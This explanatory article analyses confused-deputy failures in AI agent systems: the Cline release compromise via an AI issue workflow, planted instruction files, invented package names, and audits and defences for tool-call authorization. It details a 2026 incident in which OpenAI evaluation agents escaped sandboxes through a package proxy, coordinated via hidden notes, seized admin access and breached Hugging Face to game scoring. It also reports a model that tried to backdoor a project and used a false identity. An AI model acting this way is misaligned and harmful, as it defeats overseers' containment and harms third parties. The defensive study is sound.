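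At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an install script that added OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, to the user's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. StepSecurity, a company that monitors build systems, counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The versions of Cline that run inside code editors were unaffected.

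OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) rates the severity as low, which is reasonable for what the script did, but the person who wrote it could have published anything.

The token was probably stolen through the AI issue workflow, though this is less certain than the token's use. Cline's account describes what an attacker could have done through that workflow, and Khan calls it the most obvious path without claiming to have proved it. Two findings support this explanation. Khan found unusual failures in the nightly builds between 31 January and 3 February that matched the traces of a tool he had released. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* records that a suspicious account opened and closed a series of test issues in late January, ending on 31 January.

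Assuming that it was, the three questions give a different answer at each step:

| Step | Whose authority | Who chose the target | What the check examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude handles an issue | The workflow's, to run commands | The issue's writer | Nothing about the writer | Confused deputy |
| Nightly build uses the cache | The release workflow's, including its secrets | Whoever planted the files | Whether stored files matched an expected label | Confused deputy |
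| Someone publishes 2.3.0 | Cline's, through the stolen token | The thief | Whether the token was valid | Stolen credential |
| A user installs 2.3.0 | The user's | The thief | The user's permissions | Trojan horse |

Of the three incidents, this one most closely fits the pattern of an agent with few permissions reaching a more powerful helper. Claude could not publish anything, but the release workflow could, and it acted on material that had passed through Claude's workflow. Cline had restricted the GitHub permissions of Claude's workflow, but that did not limit the release workflow.

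Capabilities alone would not have protected the release workflow, because an outsider influenced how it used credentials it already held, which is another case of implicit designation. Provenance tracking would have marked the stored files as coming from a workflow that anyone on GitHub could start, and a check could then have kept them out of a release.

Khan's advice achieves much the same without tracking anything. He recommends that workflows with publishing secrets never use a shared cache, because the integrity of a release matters more than saving a few minutes of build time. He also advises against letting an AI tool that handles issues run commands or edit files. He suggests publishing nightly builds under a different package name, because the registries gave nightly and production credentials the same power, so separate credentials alone would not have helped. Cline removed the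 cache from its publishing workflows in February.

After the unauthorised release, version 2.3.0, Cline also said it had moved npm publishing to short-lived credentials. StepSecurity found that earlier legitimate releases had already used trusted publishing, while version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary user account. Trusted publishing did not prevent this because the registry still accepted the old token.

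### Later cases in 2026

Several later cases involved AI tools in very different ways. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) disclosed in November that an AI issue-labeling workflow for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a weakness similar to Cline's.

In October, the company Forever Security described an instruction file, found in a Downloads folder, that was intended to make Codex install a malicious package. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) summarises the finding. The file's author chose the package and tried to use the agent itself as the confused deputy to install it.

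The same article covers a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The copy was available in the code editor Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October. An Anthropic employee said the copies in Anthropic's official channels were safe. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the tampered extension gathered information about the machine and tried to open a connection for remote access. By the three questions, it was a Trojan horse. It misused the name of an AI tool, but the attack did not require the model to act.

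An agent can also be the attacker, and its attack doesn't have to rely on a confused helper. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's model spent 34 hours trying to plant a hidden weakness in an open-source project. When challenged, it used a false identity to support itself. Maintainers who review contributions face the same problem with such an agent as with a dishonest human contributor.

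### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Anyone can register such a name and wait for someone to install the package, so an attacker does not always need to hijack an existing one.

In a study presented at USENIX Security in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. They had 16 models generate 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the packages the code relied on. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for openly available models. The study collected 205,474 different invented package names.

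Many of the invented package names recurred, which makes them easier to exploit than random errors because an attacker can predict which names to register. The researchers took a sample of the prompts that had produced invented names and reran each one ten times, and 43% of those names appeared every time. An attacker could find such names by asking the same models ordinary programming questions.

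The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so its rates are weak evidence about the models that developers use in late 2026. The study also tested models that wrote code from memory, whereas an agent can look up a name in the registry before installing it and will then notice if the package is missing. Once someone registers the name, the lookup succeeds, and the agent needs another reason to doubt the package, such as its recent creation or the absence of any link to a known project.

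Package names invented by a model don't fit the three questions neatly. The attack exploits the user's authority, but the model picked the name by mistake and the attacker only supplied the package's contents. The resulting package is a Trojan horse. No outsider instructed the agent, so a defence that looks for planted text would find nothing.

### What registries and package managers changed

By late 2026, npm and other parts of the packaging system had adopted three main defences, though not to the same extent:

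| Defence | Adoption |
|---|---|
| Install scripts off by default | npm since version 12 (July 2026); pnpm, another JavaScript installer, since version 10 |
| Waiting period before installing new releases | Available as a setting in npm and pnpm |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Available through trusted publishing on npm and on PyPI, the main Python registry |

npm 12 arrived on 8 July 2026. As GitHub (2026), which owns npm, explained in advance, the installer now runs a dependency's install scripts only if the project explicitly allows them. The change also blocks the automatic compilation of packages that have no install script of their own. Socket notes that almost every worm and credential stealer to hit npm since late 2025 ran during installation, which makes this the change most likely to affect attacks like Nx and Shai-Hulud. Developers have to update their installer to benefit.

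Some packages still need their scripts, so somebody has to approve them. npm reads the approvals from the project's files, which a coding agent often has permission to edit. An agent that treats a blocked script as an error to fix could approve it. The operator needs to prevent the agent from doing so. Otherwise, the protection that the new default gives the agent's user depends on the model's judgement.

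Blocking install scripts also does not stop malicious code elsewhere in a package. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package that avoided install scripts and instead ran its malicious code when a program used it. The package had recorded millions of downloads.

Waiting periods partly address this gap because they apply to the whole package. The malicious releases of Nx, PostHog, Postman and Cline were each available for between four and eight hours, so a three-day wait would have blocked all of them. The wait works only if someone else detects the malware in time, and it also delays urgent security fixes. npm and pnpm therefore allow exceptions, but if an attacker compromises an exempted package, the wait doesn't block the malicious release. Trigger.dev's configuration exempts its own packages, which is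 sensible as long as no attacker takes control of the company's publishing.

PyPI stops accepting new files for a release after 14 days, so an attacker with stolen credentials cannot add a malicious file to an old version that people already trust. The attacker can still publish a new version. PyPI estimated that the rule would inconvenience 56 of its 15,000 most downloaded projects.

Trusted publishing removes the need for long-lived tokens like the one the Nx attackers stole and the one Cline failed to revoke. npm has also begun to phase out the most sensitive uses of tokens that bypass two-factor authentication. But under trusted publishing only the build server can publish, so an attacker who can control what it does no longer needs a token. The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that in November 2026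 attackers published malware through the release workflows of Ethersphere, a decentralised storage project. Nx requires a person to approve each release, which protects against this kind of attack better than a short-lived credential does, provided the person checks what the release contains.

*npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw in Trusted Publishing itself that exposed packages with a combined 10 million downloads. That figure measures exposure, not how many packages attackers took over.

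Worms have continued to appear since npm changed its default. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that in October an npm package contained a version of Shai-Hulud that could still steal credentials and republish other packages.

Coding agents benefit less from the new default than a person who installs a package and reads its code before using it. An agent commonly installs a project's dependencies and runs the project's tests a moment later. If a dependency is malicious, its code then runs with whatever authority the tests have. Running both steps in a sandbox without the developer's credentials would limit the damage at either step, but the sandbox still needs a way to fetch packages. Many operators provide that through a package proxy, which then becomes the more privileged helper.

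## The package proxy in OpenAI's 2026 evaluation incident

OpenAI used a package proxy in this way for the sandboxes where it trained and tested its models. In July 2026, agents in those sandboxes reached the internet through the proxy and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for a way to pass a test, and no outsider had planted instructions for them.

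### A sandbox with a package proxy

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI (2026) ran it without the filters that normally stop its models from doing high-risk security work, to measure the most they could do. Two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use with its normal safeguards. The other, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, carried out most of the attack.

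According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, each agent worked in a separate container, an isolated computing environment with tools such as a command line and an installer. Agents installed packages through Artifactory, a JFrog package proxy that OpenAI ran on its own servers. OpenAI chose this design to limit outside connections and make installations more reliable. It also gave some research workloads access to a web cache, a second helper that retrieved internet content under central controls.

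Artifactory could connect to the internet, while the ExploitGym agents had no direct internet access. Many workloads used the same Artifactory credential, so the credential alone did not identify the agent that sent a request.

### From a missing file to a break-in

The trouble started during training, two months before the break-in:

- 8 May: An agent cannot open the online files that its spreadsheet task refers to. It tries to get them through Artifactory and fails.
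- 12 May: Another agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file.
- 26 May: Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices an agent using the notes and some forbidden internet access.
- 26 June: Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to Artifactory.
- 27 June: A security alert leads responders to that run. On-call staff advise that it need not stop.
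- 4–6 July: The agents' activity overloads Artifactory. Responders discover the administrator access and rebuild the proxy with tighter rules.
- 7–8 July: OpenAI resumes its security evaluations. Agents reach the internet again and begin a new exchange of notes.
- 11–13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible.
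- 19–20 July: A new alert leads OpenAI to stop ExploitGym and connect its agents to the intrusion.
- 21 July: OpenAI publicly discloses its part.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the June alert. The responders had already worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. OpenAI does not say why the on-call staff let the run continue. They may have thought the activity was part of the test, because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software.

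According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the notes or understand their importance, although one team had seen them in May and responders in June. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

### Notes that needed no flaw

Agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. They didn't need a flaw to write the first notes, because the shared credential OpenAI had given them to install packages also let them write files that other agents could read. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes the result as a "shared memory space between agents".

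OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads in early July, and the rebuild erased the existing notes. But OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were exchanging notes, and agents using that model soon found another way to leave them. The new method did not require a login, according to the incident timeline published by Willison, a software developer.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms that the July notes required only the minimal permissions for installing packages. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The report explains that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents had noticed one another's package requests before they began to communicate. Removing permission to upload files would therefore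 not have isolated agents that still shared one store of packages.

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work and shared credentials, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR's staff reached these figures from the agents' messages and transcripts, so the evidence for the notes does not rest only on OpenAI's account. But they had only six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and agreed the questions with them. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents made mistakes. They also did not check OpenAI's technical report, which remains the main source for the events of May and June and for how OpenAI's staff responded.

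### Where Artifactory was a confused deputy

Under the three-question test, Artifactory was a confused deputy when it contacted the internet for the agents. It used its own network access to reach destinations the agents chose, and the proxy's checks failed to keep those requests within its purpose. That purpose was clear because OpenAI gave Artifactory internet access only to download and install packages. This clarity makes the case easier to classify than that of MarkItDown, the Microsoft converter whose job was to fetch whatever address it received.

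The first notes do not fit the definition of the confused deputy problem. Agents wrote them in storage that the credential covered, using permission OpenAI had given them, and other agents read them with the same permission. No agent borrowed authority from the proxy, Artifactory, to write or read a note, though one could still call it a deputy because it carried messages between agents that OpenAI meant to isolate. OpenAI had given the agents more permission than they needed and a shared place to use it. Separate storage for each agent would have stopped the notes, but a check on the proxy's outgoing requests would not have.

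The administrator access was a leak of authority, as in the Windows Installer case. A flaw led Artifactory to issue an administrator credential to a client that was not entitled to one, which let the agents control the proxy directly. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's storage, and used it to also gain administrator access.

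A package proxy also has authority over what its other clients install. Starting on 9 July, agents tried to exploit that authority by getting Artifactory to store their own software under the name of a trusted test image, a ready-made package from which OpenAI's system starts a container. Artifactory accepted the substitution, so any workload that later requested the trusted image could have received and run the agents' version, although OpenAI found no evidence that one did. This was another confused deputy, and a worrying one, because the agents misused the proxy's authority against clients that had requested the correct image.

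### Hugging Face's dataset worker

Hugging Face runs workers, programs that process the datasets users upload. These workers had access to production credentials, which let them use the company's other systems. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents, which could then upload data under those users' accounts.

The next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a worker open files on its own machine and return their contents, including production credentials. The worker used its own authority to read files that the dataset's author had chosen, without checking whether that author was entitled to see them. This made the worker a confused deputy, much like ImageMagick when an uploaded picture named another file on the server.

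Later that day, another dataset made a worker run commands. This is better described as an input-handling flaw, because the worker treated part of the data as instructions. The agents then ran code on 41 workers, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

Agents also reached Hugging Face through relays other than Artifactory. They had taken over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and used it to send requests that were difficult to send through the proxy. They also used public web tools, including a screenshot service. Those tools retrieve pages for anyone who asks, so their operators had probably allowed most of what the agents did with them.

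Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out before either company knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, so it is independent evidence that the attackers used a malicious dataset to take control of a worker and then collected credentials from it. Hugging Face found no sign that the attackers had altered public models or datasets.

The company closed the paths that let a dataset run code, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules on what could run in its clusters. The disclosure lists no change to the credentials available to a worker. Reducing those credentials would limit the harm from the next flaw, whether it let a dataset read files or run commands.

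### Why the agents attacked the proxy

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to four patterns: cheating to earn a reward, persisting on tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. Its models had never solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed in the notes. Some may just have been very hard, but METR reports the benchmark authors' estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way.

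Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. In one run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and that some earned rewards by doing so. The agents also rarely gave up, and became more likely to use the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

Later findings have cast doubt on the companies' first explanations of what the agents wanted. OpenAI said in July that the models were looking for test solutions, but METR found that agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting the main message board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they believed the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

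Some agents refused to take part in the attack, but METR's review of the transcripts found that others recognised it was outside their task and joined anyway. This contradicts a suggestion in Fortune (2026) that the models may not have considered their work cheating. Fortune quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In an example that OpenAI published, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. It treated the note as permission, although the other agent had no authority to give it. This resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from another agent working under the same operator.

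Security engineer Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the real failure was ordinary bad design, because every agent could reach one shared component that had network access. The design explains why a flaw in a single program could let them all out, and the first notes took no special skill. But it does not explain why the agents looked for a way out, or how they found several previously unknown flaws in a commercial product. OpenAI needed both a safer proxy and agents that would stop when a task was impossible.

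The incident is weak evidence about how often ordinary agents would do the same, because it was a single episode and most of it took place during tests of hacking ability with safeguards reduced. OpenAI reports from its own experiments after the incident that its normal ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Still, the earliest attempts to misuse Artifactory came from agents with much more ordinary tasks, such as the one working on a spreadsheet in May, which tried the proxy because a file was missing.

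### What OpenAI changed in its helpers

During the first repair, on 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and restricted the requests that agents could make. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt proxy failed on 6 July, but agents reached an external website less than two days after it came online. The proxy still had more network access than its clients, and the agents had found another way to use it.

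JFrog has since released fixes for its customers. It argues that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security, though it has an interest in saying so because its product had the flaws. Fast repairs shorten the time in which others can exploit a known flaw, but here OpenAI repaired the proxy within days of the outage and the agents moved on to flaws that nobody had yet reported.

After 20 July, OpenAI blocked the research containers' access to Artifactory and then removed the proxy from that environment. It is now isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that its sandboxes can reach. Two layers of network controls limit where a sandbox can connect, and OpenAI is adding measures to prevent a compromised service from opening a new route. Narrower credentials would help limit and trace what each agent does, but these network controls also address cases where an agent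 takes over the helper itself.

Under the new rules, workloads that OpenAI considers high-risk may get material from the internet only through a cached service, while others may receive permission for live requests case by case. Agents had also misused the old web cache. In late May, agents in an unrelated research workload used it to create a repository on Hugging Face with other people's exposed credentials, then set up a relay there. Agents can't use a service that only returns stored copies to send requests to other sites. However, someone still has to decide which files the agents will need, and an agent may again find that one is missing.

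## Audits and experiments on whether tool calls are checked

The credential that OpenAI's sandboxes shared showed that an agent was allowed to use the package proxy, but not which requests the proxy should carry out for it. Agent frameworks can similarly pass a model's tool calls to the tools without checking whether each call is authorized. Researchers have looked for this missing check in the frameworks' source code and measured how often models attempt unauthorized calls.

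### A well-formed payment that nobody permitted

Suppose a shop's AI agent has a tool that changes the bank account that receives the shop's payments. The tool's only argument is the account's identifier. The agent reads a message containing planted text, and its model proposes changing the account to a stranger's.

The software around the model can examine this call in three ways:

- **Tool exposure** decides which tools an agent may call at all. The shop gave the agent this tool, so the call passes.
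- **Format validation** compares the arguments with the types of value the tool expects. The stranger's identifier looks like any other, so the call passes again.
- **Per-call authorization** decides whether the agent may make this particular call, with its actual arguments. The shop has never verified the stranger's account, so the call fails.

The example is based on a test in Mellafe Zuvic's *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026). The paper calls tool exposure "capability gating", but a tool on an agent's list is not a capability in Hardy's sense, because the agent can use it on any account. With only the first two checks, the system is a confused deputy because it uses the shop's authority on an account chosen by whoever planted the text, and checks only whether the agent has the tool.

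Mellafe Zuvic treats everything the model proposes as untrusted input. The deputy is then the software that executes the call, and the model is its client, so developers can fix the deputy with an ordinary check. The check does not depend on why the model proposed the call, so it refuses access to the stranger's account whether the model read planted text or someone tampered with the model.

### What three frameworks check by default

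Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three widely used products, using specific versions so that others can examine the same code. The aim was to find out whether each product, by default, checks the actual argument values against fixed rules before a tool acts, and refuses the call if the check fails or cannot finish.

LangChain and LangGraph, related frameworks that the audit treats together, look up a tool by the name the model supplies, usually validate the shape of the input, and run the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but these functions cannot reliably block it. Developers can also add a step that asks a person for approval, but it is not included by default.

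LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then runs it with the model's arguments. If no such tool exists, the framework reports the mistake to the model and does not treat it as a security event.

The Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. A developer can limit it to certain actions and give it a key with restricted permissions. Within those limits, the public code forwards the amount, currency, customer and other details that the model chooses. The audit did not cover the internal code of Stripe's remote MCP server.

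LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit control which tools are exposed to the model, but none authorizes individual calls by default. Mellafe Zuvic confirmed this for LangChain by running its normal software with a simulated payment service. A scripted call stood in for a compromised model, and LangChain ran it, changing the account. A companion test of LlamaIndex had the same result. The finding about Stripe's toolkit comes from reading its code.

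*Delegation Without Trust* reached a similar conclusion in August. Its authors ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three met any of the paper's eight requirements for controlling delegated authority, even partly. MCP partly met some, because its authorization rules tie each access token to one server. The authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product that performs such checks, so they have an interest in finding that other systems lack them. But the two studies agree about LangGraph, and anyone can inspect the versions they used.

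### How often models propose unauthorized calls

A missing check does harm only if models propose calls the check would have stopped. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in a sandbox with simulated data and destinations that led nowhere, so no money moved and no real secret got out. The score was the share of trials in which a model attempted the unauthorized action.

The average rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models suited to high-volume work and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. GPT-4o mini attempted the action in every trial, while a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Both groups contained models with high rates, and the averages have no confidence intervals, so the threefold difference may depend heavily on which models went into each group. The grouping reflects price and likely use, and does not show which models companies actually run in their agents.

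The wording of the planted text had a large effect. In a separate set of trials, Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude request with one that presented the same action as a necessary part of the user's task:

| Model | Attempts after a crude request | Attempts after a request tied to the task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 46% |
| Latam-GPT, in English | 32% | 52% |
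| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 24% | 4% |

The increases for the first three models are too large to be due to chance. Latam-GPT's increase in English could be due to chance, and its rate in Spanish fell. Mellafe Zuvic ran a compressed version of Latam-GPT that had to write its tool calls as plain text, so the fall may reflect trouble formatting the calls as well as resistance. A test that uses only crude requests can make a model look much safer than it is.

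The *INFUSE* benchmark (October 2026) covers 19 models and a different set of attacks. A language model judged 19.6% of the attacked runs to be compromised, while a simpler automatic scorer counted 15.4%. The models openly refused in at most 1% of runs. GPT-5 often followed planted instructions as if they were a legitimate first step, then did the user's task, which it completed in 94.3% of attacked runs. A user who receives the finished work may therefore have no reason to suspect that the agent also did something else.

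For some tasks, the operator can simply remove the tool. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, tried this and three other controls on an agent running GPT-5.1, with ten runs before and ten after each change:

| Unsafe behaviour | Control | Runs before | Runs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a command line when file tools were enough | Restrict the list of tools | 4 | 0 |
| Following instructions planted in files | Filter the content | 9 | 5 |
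| Reading secrets from the agent's environment | Remove the secrets | 10 | 0 |
| Running a build pipeline whose script leaked secrets | Check against a policy | 10 | 0 |

The last row is closest to the privileged-helper problem, since a build pipeline often has access that the agent lacks. Ten runs are too few to estimate a rate, and Goel presents the experiment as an illustration. Still, filtering the text was the only control that left any unsafe runs, while the other three changed what the agent could reach or do.

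### ScopeGate, stage by stage

Mellafe Zuvic's proposed check, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools. It receives the name of the tool, the arguments and some trusted information about the session, and it uses no language model to decide. It works through five stages:

1. **Scope.** ScopeGate refuses any tool that the operator's policy does not list.
2. **Authorization.** For each argument that the policy restricts, such as an account or a web address, the value must appear on a list of approved values.
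3. **Money ceiling.** In a payment or refund, the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a fixed maximum.
4. **Idempotency.** Some actions require a trusted key that identifies the request, so that the payment service can recognise a repeat and avoid paying twice. ScopeGate refuses the call if the key is missing.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows a call only if it has passed every earlier stage. An error at any point also leads to a refusal.

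In the shop example, the call passes the first stage and fails the second.

The operator must write the policy without using model output, even indirectly, and keep it fixed during the conversation. Otherwise, the planted text that changed the account in the call might also add that account to the approved list. Keeping the policy out of the conversation is a sensible precaution because *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agent frameworks can present untrusted text again at a higher instruction level.

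ScopeGate resembles a capability system in that the agent can reach only targets the operator has approved. But the operator's list applies to every call in the session and does not record which user or document prompted each call. The money ceiling applies to each call separately, and the published procedure keeps no running total, so an operator who wants to limit a day's refunds needs another rule.

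Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate on a fixed set of 48 unauthorized calls, which included disguised account names, values of the wrong type and unusual amounts. ScopeGate refused all of them. In another test, the model GLM-5.2 played an attacker and received the reason for each refusal before trying again. Over 40 rounds, it produced 29 unauthorized calls, which ScopeGate refused, two legitimate calls, which ScopeGate allowed, and nine malformed outputs.

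The last test used a simulated payment assistant. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air each attempted an unauthorized payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls from the two models.

### What no failures in 29 attempts can rule out

If a fraction *p* of unauthorized calls could get past ScopeGate, and attempts were independent, the chance of 29 refusals in a row would be (1 − *p*)²⁹. For a failure rate of 10%, that chance is a little under 5%, so by the usual 5% standard the test would rule out failure rates above roughly 10%. It would not rule out a rate of 5%, which would still produce 29 refusals in a row about 23% of the time.

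However, the attempts were not independent. One model made all of them against one policy, and it made each new attempt after receiving ScopeGate's reason for refusing the last. Many may have been variations on the same idea. ScopeGate also gives the same answer to the same call in the same context, so repeating a call adds no information. The 10% figure is what an idealised test of that size could show, not an estimate of ScopeGate's failure rate.

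The 48 fixed calls are no better suited to such an estimate, because Mellafe Zuvic wrote them to probe particular weaknesses. They exposed a flaw in an earlier version of ScopeGate, which accepted a special value meaning "not a number" as an amount. Mellafe Zuvic fixed it and then counted no failures on the same set. Finding the flaw was useful, but a design usually does well on the tests its developer used to repair it. Stronger evidence would require attacks by researchers with no stake in ScopeGate.

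A better argument for ScopeGate is that an account missing from an exact list cannot pass the authorization stage, however persuasive the planted text is, unless the code or the list is wrong. A reader can check this logic directly.

The trials provide weaker evidence of how often ScopeGate would obstruct ordinary work. It refused none of the ten legitimate calls, but by the same calculation its false-refusal rate could still be as high as about 26%. A shop with new suppliers every week would also have to keep its approved list up to date, which the experiment did not test.

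### When the target is permitted and the value is wrong

Checking that a payment goes to an approved account does not ensure that the amount is correct. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, describes an agent that handles a dispute over damaged goods. The order record authorizes a refund of $899.99. The buyer's evidence contains a false claim about the refund rules, and the agent issues $1,074.99 instead. The refund tool and the recipient are both correct, so ScopeGate would allow either amount if its money ceiling were above both.

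The study built 90 cases of this kind, in which the planted text changes the outcome of the user's task instead of replacing the task. The attacks succeeded in an average of 17.0% of runs across five models. A defence called Progent, which uses policies written by a language model to restrict tools and their arguments, only reduced the success rate to 15.4%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 95.3% to 74.9%.

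Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at two models, using Progent and another defence, DRIFT, which checks each call against a plan. The defences blocked 11 of the agents' 173 harmful calls, all through checks on the arguments. Checks on which tool the agent was using blocked none, because the task required that tool.

This result supports Mellafe Zuvic's distinction between exposing a tool and authorizing a call, but it also shows that checking arguments is not enough if the policy lacks the right information. Progent can update its policies from tool results during a task, which ScopeGate forbids. An operator could write a better refund rule that requires the amount to match the order record. But every value that matters would need such a rule, and free text such as an email body is much harder to restrict.

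Zhang and colleagues recommend accepting each important tool-call argument only from a source with the authority to set it. This is a form of provenance tracking, which can make a system less useful in practice. In their study, CaMeL, which uses provenance tracking, limited successful attacks to 1.3% but completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks.

### SEAgent and requests that pass between agents

In a multi-agent system, an agent with permission to make a tool call may make it at the request of an agent without that permission. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with a household system in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. A user installs a third-party search agent that cannot operate the front-door lock but can message a trusted agent that can. The trusted agent unlocks the door when the search agent asks. The researchers got the same result when text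 planted in a search result steered a benign search agent.

The trusted agent is the confused deputy here, and the search agent is its client. Checking whether the trusted agent may use the lock would not help, because it has permission. ScopeGate's list of approved targets would not help either if it included the front door.

Ji and colleagues propose SEAgent, which builds a graph of users, agents, tools and databases and adds an arrow each time information passes from one to another. When the trusted agent tries to open the door, the graph contains a path from the search agent through the trusted agent to the lock. SEAgent checks this path against its rules before the tool runs.

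The rules refer to labels instead of individual programs. Each tool has five labels: the kind of thing it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output is private. Agents are labeled for trustworthiness, and databases for trustworthiness and privacy. A rule specifies a path, a condition on the labels along it, and whether to allow the action, deny it or ask the user. The rule for the household case denies any path from an unverified agent to a tool above the lowest sensitivity, however many other agents lie between them.

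SEAgent needs someone to label the agents and tools correctly, whereas IPC Inspection on Android relied on the permissions that apps already had. If no rule matches a path, SEAgent allows the action. This default makes SEAgent easier to add to an existing system than ScopeGate, but an omitted rule or a mistaken label can leave a dangerous call unchecked.

In tests with single agents, SEAgent stopped every attack:

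| Test | Unprotected agent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks | 39.1% | 0% |
| Successful attacks on an extended version of InjecAgent, by type of attack | 7–80% | 0% |
| False alarms on ordinary tasks needing one or two tools | Not applicable | 0% |
| False alarms on ordinary tasks needing three or more tools | Not applicable | 5.1% |

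The false-alarm figures come from API-Bank, while blocking was measured on two other benchmarks, so the figures do not show how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks the same rules would have stopped. One rule forbids unfiltered outside information from leading to any moderately or highly sensitive write action. An agent that reads an emailed invoice and pays it at its user's request would break this rule. Both false alarms in the test arose similarly, when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the alarms but also the protection against a tampered article.

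SEAgent's overhead depended on the set-up. Checking the rules took less than a hundredth of a second on average. SEAgent also has a memory component that retrieves relevant parts of earlier exchanges along with their history. On short tasks, this component roughly tripled the running time in some cases, from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds. The agent's accuracy on tasks with two tools fell from 74% to 50%, although it rose in the other groups. In longer conversations between several agents, the memory component cut the text the models processed by about a third or more.

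Evidence is scarcest for the multi-agent confused deputy. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for it and relied on a case study. They measured SEAgent's overhead with several agents, but without labelling the tools or enforcing any rules. So there is no false-alarm rate for multi-agent systems, where long message chains give SEAgent more paths to match.

### Whether the check belongs in the framework

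Framework makers can reasonably argue that application developers should handle authorization, because a general framework cannot know which bank accounts belong to a shop or how large a refund the shop allows. LangChain's security policy tells developers to give an application only the permissions it needs, and to assume that a model may use those permissions in any way they allow. Microsoft's guidance for its Agent Framework calls security a "shared responsibility" and tells developers to treat the model's arguments as untrusted input and compare them with known good values, much as ScopeGate does.

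Developers can follow this advice with existing tools. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* describes an application that always pauses an agent for a person's approval before the agent creates a refund. *Delegation Without Trust* also acknowledges that none of the frameworks it examined claims to be an authorization system.

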